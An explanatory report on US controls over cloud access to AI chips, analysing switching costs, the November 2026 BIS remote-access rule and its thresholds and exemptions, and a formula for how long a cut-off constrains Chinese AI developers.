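# Switching Costs in Cloud Markets and the Durability of Compute Access Controls

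## Renting compute, losing access and the cost of changing supplier

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Many developers rent these chips from cloud providers, which sell the use of their computers over a network. A state with legal authority over the chips or the companies that rent them out can therefore deny compute to a particular user. A rule that does this is a compute access control, and the moment the user loses access is the cut-off.

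The United States is better placed than any other country to impose such rules. The World Bank estimates that the country accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. Three US firms, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, held almost two thirds of the global cloud market in 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. But a user who loses access will look for another supplier, and how long the control remains effective depends on how quickly that user can move to compute the US government cannot restrict.

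### What a cloud customer rents

Biglaiser, Crémer and Mantovani (2024), in *The Economics of the Cloud*, describe the industry as the rental of computation capacity and divide it into three layers. In the lowest, infrastructure as a service, the provider supplies machines and the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications. An AI developer at this layer rents a block of chips in a data centre and does the rest itself. In the middle layer, platform as a service, the provider also runs the underlying system and the customer brings only its own application. In a managed training service, for example, the developer hands over code and data, and the provider spreads the job across the chips and restarts it when a machine fails. The top layer, software as a service, is a finished application. Access to a finished AI model through an interface is closest to this layer, since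 the customer sends requests and receives answers without dealing with the chips. Biglaiser and colleagues note that the boundaries between layers are blurry and keep moving.

Customers at each layer can take different things to a new supplier. A developer that rents bare chips keeps its own software and can, in principle, install it on another provider's machines. A developer that relies on a managed service loses part of its working system when it leaves. A company that only sends requests to a model has little to move, but it loses access to the model, and a substitute will not behave in exactly the same way.

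Developers usually rent compute for financial reasons. Owning the machines involves capital spending and operational complexity, as S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* notes, whereas renting lets a young company use equipment that only large firms could once afford. Biglaiser and colleagues even write that OpenAI could not have developed its models without the public cloud. Renting also suits uneven demand. A developer may need thousands of chips for a few months of training and far fewer afterwards, and a provider with many customers can use the idle chips to serve others.

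US export rules barred Chinese companies from getting the most powerful chips, so some rented remote access instead, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that overseas data centres could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

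### Selling a chip and selling its use

An export control on chips applies at shipment, so buyers can keep using the chips they already have. A ban on sales stops their stock from growing, while the existing chips age. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2023 that data centres in China could still run the advanced chips they had acquired before the US controls of 7 October 2022.

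A customer with remote access uses chips over a network without possessing them. The provider supplies the service day by day and can end it at any time, so a control on remote access can take away compute that the customer already depends on, in the middle of a project.

For years, US rules restricted shipping chips but not renting access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, held that its regulations applied to goods, software and technology, and that access to a cloud server was a service. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in a third country or in the United States.

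CSET found that the regulations as they then stood gave BIS one legal basis for acting. It could restrict the activities of "US persons", a category that covers US citizens wherever they live, permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the country. A foreign provider could get around such a restriction by removing US persons from its China sales team, and CSET advised against trying to impose one at the time. BIS can also attach conditions to chip exports, so that a foreign data centre that wants the chips must accept limits on whom it serves. In May 2026, Tan described this as a power that BIS had but had not used. BIS has since used it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026.

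Supporters of compute access controls argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip while allowing its computing power to be rented. They are largely right about training, because rented compute is enough for training frontier models and for most commercial work. Tan's exceptions are autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, which need chips on site. A state that cares mainly about who trains powerful models therefore gains little from a sales ban that leaves rental open.

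### Switching cost, lock-in and multi-homing

A switching cost is the money and time a customer must spend or forgo, and the risk they must take, to change supplier. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to any investment specific to the current seller that the customer would have to make again for a new one. For example, a customer who changes banks must fill in forms, redirect a salary and reset every standing payment, repeating work they already did for the old bank.

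The cloud equivalent is a company that has built its product around one provider's managed services. Biglaiser and colleagues write that firms moving existing systems into the cloud must often restructure them heavily to get the full benefit. Much of that work is specific to one provider's tools and is of no use elsewhere. Customers can also become tied to a chip supplier. CIO Dive reports on a Stanford study of the computing packages that big technology firms sell to governments and companies seeking more control. It notes that customers who adopt Nvidia's packages would find it costly to switch to rivals such as Intel or AMD.

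A customer is locked in when switching to a better supplier would cost more than the customer would gain. Suppose a company pays $10 million a year for rented chips and a rival supplier offers the same service for $8 million. Switching would save the company $6 million over three years. It would switch if the move cost $5 million in engineering time, testing and delayed work, but would stay if the move cost $7 million.

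Most evidence on cloud markets concerns that comparison, but a cut-off changes it. Once its old supplier will not sell to it at any price, the company in the example weighs the $7 million against the whole value of the work it does on the chips, rather than against a discount. That work must be worth at least the $10 million a year it was willing to pay, so the company will move if it can find another supplier. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, remark that lock-in is "seldom absolute". A record of customers who rarely switch shows that the discounts on offer were too small to move them, but it is weak evidence that they could not have moved. After a cut-off, the switching cost determines how long the user goes without compute and how much work is lost in the meantime, rather than whether the user leaves.

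Multi-homing, which the cloud industry calls multi-cloud, means using two or more suppliers at once. A person with accounts at two banks is multi-homing, and if one bank fails, their salary can go to the other within days. A company that runs some of its systems on AWS and others on Google Cloud has already incurred part of the switching cost, because its engineers know both. Biglaiser and colleagues add that the company gains bargaining power over each provider. Their impression is that most organisations of any significant size work this way. Their report received research funding from Microsoft.

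A second supplier, however, protects a customer against a compute access control only if the same rule does not apply to that supplier. AWS and Google Cloud are separate companies, but both are subject to US rules. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a more useful hedge. It has used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres while also buying from the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon and spending on chips of its own.

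### Three senses of non-US compute

Compute can be non-US by location, by provider or by chip. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates control over AI compute into the same three levels: the territory where the data centre stands, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the firm whose chips power it. These can be different countries, so whether each case below counts as outside US control depends on the level used.

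| Data centre | Non-US by location? | Non-US by provider? | Non-US by chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US cloud firm's site in Malaysia, with Nvidia chips | Yes | No | No |
| A Japanese provider's site abroad, with Nvidia chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| An Alibaba site in China, with Alibaba's own chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An Alibaba site in Virginia, with Nvidia chips | No | Yes | No |

US firms commonly operate data centres abroad. Tan puts US cloud companies' investment in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. The host country has jurisdiction over such a site, but international law also lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so Washington can give orders to the operator. To estimate how much compute is in this position, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing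 and planned data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value, a rough proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the US share of value was 56%. The paper could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so US firms account for about three quarters of the value whose operator is known. Data collection ended in late 2024 and some of the projects were only plans, so the figures indicate only an order of magnitude.

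Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's US-designed B200 chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 chips of the same generation through a data centre in Indonesia. No US company runs these sites and no US territory is involved. Controls that follow the chips still apply in full, because the operator needs US permission for the hardware, whereas controls that worked only through US persons would probably miss these sites. Dependence on US-designed chips is also widespread. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the Oxford study of compute sovereignty found cloud AI infrastructure powered almost entirely by a single chip maker.

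Only a data centre with Chinese chips is non-US in all three senses. Alibaba, which runs China's best-known cloud business, designs its own AI chips, and in September 2026 its chief executive called the newest, the Zhenwu V900, the most powerful in China. But a Chinese firm may have its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea, and US rules restrict what those manufacturers may make for Chinese designers. Those rules can affect future orders from TSMC, but not chips that Chinese factories have already delivered.

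### How switching costs shape a control

The higher the switching costs, the longer a control affects users who already depend on the compute it covers. A developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips, and whose staff have never used anything else, may lose many months, while one that already runs part of its work on Huawei chips loses less time. How long the effect lasts in practice depends on the size of these costs and on whether there is enough compute elsewhere for users to move to.

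This gives a state a reason to let foreigners become dependent. Nvidia has argued that broad access to American compute locks foreign developers into the US ecosystem, and the Trump administration's export policy, as Tan describes it, leaned toward this view for a time. In Klemperer's account, firms similarly sell cheaply at first to win customers who will find it hard to leave. Advocates of cloud controls answer that Chinese developers use the rented chips to catch up with US developers.

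In Klemperer's account, customers who face switching costs consider the prices they expect in future as well as today's, and a customer who expects to lose access altogether has a stronger reason to look ahead. Fear of being trapped makes users prepare to leave, which lowers the switching cost before any cut-off. The European Union, a US ally, is doing this through its Cloud and AI Development Act. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers of requirements for European ownership and localisation, which are meant to keep non-EU providers away from sensitive work. However, Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that the packages US firms sell under the name of sovereignty often rearrange a customer's dependence rather than end it. A national cloud full of Nvidia chips is non-US by location, and perhaps by provider, but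 is still exposed to any control that applies to the chips wherever they are.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving as much as half of its budget for renting and buying such hardware to domestic suppliers, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has decided how much to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces its new rule. The sources also say that Chinese factories cannot make chips fast enough to meet demand.

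## Who the current controls cut off, and what counts as leaving

The rule that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are watching restricts cloud access by controlling the chips that go into data centres. BIS took the position in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover cloud access, and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The November rule narrows this position. Renting out a chip is still not an export, but a company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to customers from certain countries.

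### The licence requirement

In US export law, a re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. The licence requirement can cover both, so it can apply to a chip wherever it goes abroad, for as long as the chip exists.

The restricted customers are companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is restricted. A company with a Singaporean parent is not restricted, even if many of its engineers are Chinese citizens. The rule applies whether the compute reaches the customer directly or indirectly, so selling to the Beijing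 company through a reseller still requires a licence.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement by declining to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. If a data centre starts serving restricted customers on a large scale after its chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence. Another law firm alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase. US export rules normally ignore a small share of US content in a foreign-made product, but BIS has withdrawn that allowance here, so a server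 built in Taiwan around an American chip is fully covered.

BIS will review licence applications case by case and has not announced a presumption of refusal, so some restricted customers may keep their access under licence.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The licence requirement applies only when a data centre gives restricted customers access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many developers used to train models in 2023 and 2024. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

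The equivalent number is smaller for newer chips. These figures use the peak speeds in Nvidia's published specifications:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| Rubin, at its training speed | about 140,000 | about 86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so the threshold is a little more than one rack. The arrangements that brought Chinese offshore computing to public attention are far above it. The 15,000 B200 chips that Tencent agreed to rent through a Japanese provider have a combined TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia total about seven times the threshold.

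A customer just below the threshold can still run experiments, adapt existing models and run them for a modest number of users, but training a large model from scratch would be slow. Compute worth 12 million TPP has a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training jobs never reach the peak, and it is reasonable to assume they achieve 40% of it, or 3 × 10^17. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At the assumed speed, a training run of that size would take about 13 months, or roughly half as long on 8-bit numbers.

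The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", meaning sites that their operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider with three connected buildings in Johor, for example, would probably have to count them together. Without this provision, whether an operator exceeded the limit would depend on how it divided its chips among buildings, which has little bearing on how much compute a customer can use. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding sites together as key issues for companies to raise with BIS.

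### When existing customers lose access

Estimates of how long the control holds depend on when the cut-off happens. For new chips it was 19 November 2026, when the rule took effect, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence.

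Under the rule, a data centre that carries on without a licence after that will "face future export restrictions". This threatens the provider's supply of new chips, so an operator planning to install the next generation of Nvidia chips has far more to lose than one that has finished building and expects to run its present machines until they wear out.

Providers also face legal risk over what they did before November. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS treated some of those projects as past violations, providers might end contracts well before February. If a court rejected its position, or if BIS granted licences freely, customers could keep their access for much longer. 17 February is therefore only a central estimate of when existing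 customers will lose access, but it still gives them about three months' notice to copy data, test other suppliers and finish training runs.

### Five countries and two exemptions

The rule also introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted to restricted users, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. A Malaysian operator that serves only Malaysian banks must now apply for a licence for new chips, but it can keep using those it has. BIS also threatens consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States and a lower standing in the US export control system.

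Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the country licence requirement if the exporter files certain reports. They are still subject to the rule on restricted customers, so an American cloud firm in Malaysia can import chips without a country licence but needs a licence to rent them to Alibaba on a large scale. US firms will therefore probably own a growing share of new capacity in the five countries, which would bring more of the region's compute within reach of US controls through the provider's nationality as well as through the chip.

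The second exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS reasons that online shops and social media companies do not pose the same security threat when they use chips for this purpose. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance because recommendation is central to TikTok. The company could keep renting chips abroad to choose videos while losing access to the same kind of chips for training language models. A provider would then need to know how a customer was using the chips as well as who the customer was, and both uses can run on identical hardware.

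### How the United States arrived at the rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, along with new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can run the model. Industry and several allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS never did. The November 2026 rule formally withdraws it.

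The May 2025 announcement unintentionally created a possible loophole. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), exporters could send Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year. The number of chips shipped this way is unknown. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China even when they were located elsewhere. That guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. The November rule goes further by covering existing services as well as new shipments.

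Controls on direct sales loosened during the same period. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review, and capped those sales at 50% of the volume sold to US customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. With US approval, a Chinese developer may therefore be able to buy H200s for its own building in Shanghai, while its Malaysian provider needs a licence to rent it large numbers of the same chip.

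The House of Representatives has passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access itself under export control law. BIS would then no longer need the movement of a chip as the legal basis for its controls. *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), listed the bill on 4 December among legislation still pending. The proposed Cloud Security Act has not become law either.

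The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but can be changed later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing data centres. The threshold, the country list and the exemptions could all change after that, and estimates based on today's text would then need to be redone.

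### How much Chinese compute is abroad

The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign compute makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. That would raise the compute Chinese users rent abroad from about 30 units for every 100 at home to 47. Rented compute would have to grow by more than half in a year if compute inside China stayed flat, and by more if it grew. The projected growth is consistent with Tan's report that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on long contracts.

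For Chinese users as a group, 23% is roughly the most the rule could remove this year. The actual loss would be smaller, because the total probably includes some recommender work, some customers below the threshold and some providers that will obtain licences. The loss of projected growth is arguably larger. A Chinese developer that planned to add capacity mainly through foreign rental in 2027 must find chips elsewhere or do without, even if it keeps everything it rents today. The loss is also uneven. A national average of 23% could include one laboratory that trains entirely in Malaysia and another that has never rented a chip outside China.

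Economist Alicia García Herrero estimates that 32% of the data centre capacity now operating in four Southeast Asian countries is linked to China, with an upper bound of 63%. The match with the Institute for Progress's figure for 2027 is a coincidence, since her percentage is a share of the region's capacity and the institute's is a share of China's compute. Her figure is a better guide to how much business the region's providers could lose than to how much compute Chinese developers could lose, for which it is a poor guide. Data centre capacity also includes ordinary servers that store files and run websites, which the rule does not cover. A link to China is also a looser test than the location of the customer's ultimate parent, which determines whether BIS requires a licence.

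The true share could be as high as 63%, about twice the central estimate of 32%, which implies that much of the region's capacity has owners or customers that are hard to identify from outside. BIS has the same difficulty enforcing the rule, as do data centres checking whom they serve. Providers do not publish customer lists, so both estimates are best read as orders of magnitude.

Smuggling adds another uncertainty. Nanos and colleagues write that, according to SemiAnalysis's own data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If a modern AI chip draws very roughly 1.4 to 2 kilowatts of power, including its share of the server, network and cooling, that is somewhere between 750,000 and a million chips. The estimate comes from one firm and would be hard for anyone else to check. The November rule does little about these chips, because they are already inside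 China and their users do not depend on a foreign provider. If the estimate is about right and the Institute for Progress counted fewer smuggled chips than SemiAnalysis did, rented foreign compute is a smaller part of China's real total than 23%.

### Which moves take a user out of reach

A user has left the control only when its work runs on compute that Washington cannot take away by enforcing or tightening the same rules. Many legal moves do not meet this test. The November rule depends mainly on the chip, not on the location or the provider's nationality. If a Chinese customer moves from a Malaysian provider to a Japanese one and both use Nvidia chips, the new provider needs the same licence as the old one.

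| Where the work goes | Licence needed for a Chinese customer above the threshold? | Non-US by |
|---|---|---|
| A Japanese provider's site, with Nvidia chips | Yes | Location, provider |
| A US cloud firm's site in Malaysia, with Nvidia chips | Yes | Location |
| A data centre in the United States, with Nvidia chips | Apparently not | None of the three |
| The customer's own site in China, with new H200 chips | Yes, to buy the chips | Location, provider |
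| A site in China, with chips designed and made in China | No | Location, provider, chip |

Chinese companies that rent chips in US data centres seem to remain outside the licence requirement, as they were before November. BIS's text refers to data centres "wherever located", but the requirement applies to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. None of these happens when an operator in Virginia buys a chip from an American supplier. This gap would give Chinese companies little protection, because the US government has more legal power over a data centre in Virginia than over one abroad, and the Remote Access Security Act could close it.

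Buying H200 chips for use in China gives the customer more security. Once the chips are in its own building, no provider can switch them off, and a later change in US policy would stop only further purchases. The customer still depends on the United States for replacements, spare parts and expansion, and US officials decide how many chips it can buy.

Users who switch to Chinese chips move furthest beyond the reach of US controls, but BIS has kept a provision that extends its authority to certain advanced chips made abroad with US technology, which may include those that Taiwanese factories make for Chinese designers. The November rule also makes such chips harder to obtain. When a foreign factory makes an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a restricted data centre chip unless the factory or the designer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS now allows fewer ways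 to show this, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Chinese designers that relied on foreign factories will have to move more of their orders to factories in China.

Some users don't need to leave, or need to move only part of their work. A Chinese retailer that rents chips abroad only to recommend products can stay where it is. A small laboratory that uses 200 H100 chips is below the threshold, unless the data centre's other restricted customers push the total over it. ByteDance might keep its recommender systems on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and move only its model training to Huawei or Cambricon chips in China. It would then lose only the compute it used for training, and its recovery time would depend on how quickly it could get that training running on different hardware.

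## How to calculate the time a control holds

How much a cut-off hurts ByteDance, or any other user, depends on how long the user goes without compute and how much of the lost compute it eventually replaces. Economists have a well-developed theory of switching costs, but it mostly concerns customers who are free to stay with their supplier. The method below adapts that theory to customers who have to leave. It is a simplified calculation made for this purpose, not an established formula, and its results are only as accurate as the estimates used.

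### When customers move by choice

A customer who is free to stay will move only if the gain from moving exceeds the switching cost, S. The gain usually arrives over several years, and money that arrives later is worth less today, so the customer discounts it. If a new supplier would save the customer an amount D each year for n years, and the discount rate is r, the customer moves when

D/(1+r) + D/(1+r)² + … + D/(1+r)ⁿ > S

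The company in the earlier example could save $2 million a year for three years by moving to a cheaper rival. At a discount rate of 10%, those savings are worth about $4.97 million today, so the company would narrowly reject a move that cost $5 million.

Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Competition in the Cloud*, apply the same logic to two competing cloud providers. A customer moves from provider A to provider B if B's lower price and better fit are together worth more than A's egress fee (the charge for moving data out) plus the cost of rebuilding the customer's systems at B. They find that if a regulator caps the fee, providers can have an incentive to raise the cost of rebuilding, for instance by making customers more dependent on proprietary tools. S may therefore fall by less than the fee does. Microsoft supported the research with a grant.

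Sellers take switching costs into account when they set prices. Farrell and Klemperer model this with two identical sellers and one customer who buys in two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. In the second period, the customer's existing seller can charge almost c₂ + S, because a customer who moved to a rival charging c₂ would also have to pay the switching cost S. Both sellers foresee this profit and compete for it by cutting the first-period price to c₁ − S. The customer pays c₁ + c₂ in total, the same as it would without switching costs. Customers often do worse in real markets. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) shows that competing firms can charge the same prices as a cartel would.

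The customer in the two-period model never moves, whether S is $1 million or $1 billion, because the existing seller always keeps its price just low enough. A low rate of switching is therefore compatible with almost any switching cost. The extra amount customers pay each year to stay is more informative, but it is much smaller than S. In their 2024 report, Biglaiser and colleagues show that competition limits the existing seller's total extra profit over the whole relationship to S. If the relationship continues indefinitely and the discount rate is 10%, the seller can charge an extra 9% of S each year. A customer that pays $1 million a year more than a rival would charge may thus face a switching cost of about $11 million.

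Estimates of switching costs from ordinary markets can also be far too high for a customer who is forced to switch. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal purchases that put the average cost of changing brand at $3.43, more than the price of any brand. That figure measures the discount a rival would need to offer to tempt a household away. If the household's usual cereal disappeared from the shops, the household would buy another and lose very little.

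Some switching costs shrink with repetition. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer pays once for each supplier, from transactional costs, which it pays at every move. Porting, the work of adapting software to different chips or services, is largely a learning cost. A developer that has ported its training software to Huawei chips can go back to Nvidia chips and later return to Huawei's for less than the first move cost, as long as it keeps the ported software up to date. Copying its data is a transactional cost and stays about the same each time. If Washington imposed a control, lifted it in a trade deal and then imposed it again, the second cut-off would probably cost the same developer less than the first.

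### A precedent from car manufacturing

A cloud customer that has been cut off is in a similar position to a manufacturer that loses a supplier to a fire or a flood. In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) developed a way for the Ford Motor Company to estimate its losses from such disruptions. They gave each supplier site a time to recover, which is how long it would need to return to full operation. They then simulated losing each site for that long, and calculated how much production or profit Ford would lose if it made the best possible use of its remaining stock and suppliers. With this method, Ford could rank its risks without first estimating how likely each fire or flood was.

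A study of 4,534 sites in Ford's supply chain found that a disruption at 2,773 of them would not have reduced Ford's production, while a disruption at 408 would have had a very high impact. The size of the loss did not correlate with how much Ford spent at the site. One hidden risk was a cheap sensor used in many vehicles. It would likewise be a mistake to measure a compute user's loss by its rental bill. A start-up might pay a few million dollars a month for chips that support its entire business, while a larger company could spend ten times as much on experiments it can postpone.

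Two differences between car parts and compute affect the method. Ford can keep building cars for a while from stocked parts, but nobody can store compute, so a cloud customer that loses access starts losing output almost immediately. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also assume that a supplier eventually returns to full operation. A user that loses its Nvidia chips may get back only part of what it had, so the calculation needs another term for the share of lost compute that the replacement never supplies.

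### How long recovery takes

Recovery time, R, is the number of months from the cut-off until replacement compute is running the user's work. The user has to leave its old contract to free the money committed there, move its data, port its software and find enough capacity at a new supplier. Suppose leaving the contract takes one month, moving the data one month, porting four months and finding capacity six months.

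If the user can do all the steps at the same time, R is the length of the slowest one, six months. If each step must wait for the previous one, R is the sum, 12 months. Most real moves fall somewhere in between. For example, engineers can't finish porting until they have some of the new chips to test on. If porting couldn't start until all the capacity was available, those two steps alone would take ten months. A user that gets a small batch of test chips early can avoid most of this delay.

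Notice shortens R because the user can start recovering before the cut-off. With the three months' notice under the November rule, a user could cut a six-month recovery to three months and a 12-month recovery to nine, but only if it spent all of that time on the steps that were holding it up. Copying data for three months does not help a user whose new chips will take six months to arrive. Users can also waste notice by waiting to see whether their provider gets a licence.

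### The loss from a cut-off

The formula for a user's loss has six inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Monthly value of the work that the user's compute supports | $100 million |
| m | Share of that compute already with a supplier the control does not affect | 0.3 |
| R | Recovery time in months | 6 |
| g | Lasting gap, as a share of the lost compute | 0.5 |
| H | Horizon, the number of months over which to count the loss | 24 |
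| S | Money spent on the move | Added separately |

Loss = (1−m) × v × [R + g × (H−R)] + S

At the cut-off, the user keeps a share m of its compute and loses the remaining 1−m. It lacks all of the lost compute for R months, then a share g of it for the remaining H−R months. S covers only the money the user spends on the move, including engineers' time and egress fees, because R already accounts for the delay. The formula applies when R is no longer than H.

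In the example, the user loses compute worth $70 million a month during six months of recovery, or $420 million. Half of the lost compute never comes back, so the user loses another $35 million a month for 18 months, or $630 million. The total is $1,050 million, excluding S.

The same inputs show whether the user will move at all. If it never replaced the lost compute, it would lose $70 million a month for all 24 months, or $1,680 million. Moving therefore saves it $630 million, and it will move if S is less than that. The general condition is

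(1−m) × v × (1−g) × (H−R) > S

This condition applies to users who are forced to move, and it corresponds to the one for users who move by choice. Few users' switching costs are likely to exceed the left-hand side. But if the replacement is very poor, so that g is close to 1, even a modest S could lead the user to give up the work.

### Temporary and durable pressure

Changing R and g separately shows where the pressure on a user comes from. The table uses the same example, with S left out, and adds a horizon of five years:

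| Case | Loss over 24 months | Loss over 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| R = 6, g = 0.5 | $1,050 million | $2,310 million |
| R = 2, g = 0.5 | $910 million | $2,170 million |
| R = 6, g = 0 | $420 million | $420 million |
| R = 2, g = 0 | $140 million | $140 million |

Cutting recovery from six months to two saves the user $140 million if the gap stays at one half. Closing the gap while recovery still takes six months saves $630 million over two years and $1,890 million over five. Over two years, recovering one month sooner saves the user $35 million, as much as narrowing the gap by just under three percentage points.

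Switching costs mainly determine R and S, so the pressure they put on the user ends once the user has paid for the move and completed it. A control that relied on them alone would lose its force within R months. Durable pressure comes from the lasting gap, which depends on how much compute other suppliers can provide. High switching costs can give a state some leverage if it wants a concession within a few months, but to hold back a country's AI developers for years, it needs the alternatives to remain scarce or poor.

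### Leaving before a cut-off

Users do not have to wait for a cut-off before they prepare for one. It pays to keep a second supplier when

yearly chance of a cut-off × loss that preparation avoids > yearly cost of the second supplier

The cost on the right is the extra cost compared with using one supplier. It includes engineers who know the second system, less efficient chips and any discount the user loses by splitting its spending.

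Suppose the user in the example started with all its compute at one supplier, so that m was zero. A cut-off would cost it $1,500 million. Moving 30% of its compute to an unaffected supplier in advance would reduce the loss by $450 million, to $1,050 million. If the second supplier cost an extra $40 million a year, it would be worth having only if the yearly chance of a cut-off was above about 9%. At 10%, the user would pay for an average of ten years before a cut-off, or $400 million in total, to avoid a loss of $450 million.

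A user can also prepare by making it easier to switch providers. In their 2024 report, Biglaiser and colleagues write that cloud customers choose part of their own switching cost when they decide how far to rely on a provider's proprietary services. Leaving would be expensive for Netflix, they say, because its engineers have become experts in Amazon's cloud. In the example with m at zero, cutting recovery time from six months to two would avoid $200 million of losses. At a 10% yearly chance of a cut-off, it would be worth spending up to $20 million a year on software that is easier to move.

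In an ordinary market, customers who lower their own switching costs help other customers, because providers have to compete harder on price. Before a cut-off, however, early movers may hurt the others by taking scarce replacement capacity. A user that expects its rivals to leave therefore has a reason to leave first, even if the condition above does not quite hold.

Announcing a control sharply raises the chance of a cut-off. A user certain of a cut-off would pay up to $450 million to have 30% of its compute elsewhere in time. But after the announcement it may have only 90 days, and new capacity takes six months to arrive. Tencent's possible shift to domestic suppliers would raise m while there is still time.

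### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats every unit of compute as equally valuable. In the example, the user has 65% of its original compute after it recovers, and loses $35 million a month. It would probably drop its least valuable work first, so the true loss might be closer to $20 million a month. The formula can also understate the loss when the user is training a leading model. With half the chips, a training run takes about twice as long, and a rival may release a better model in the meantime.

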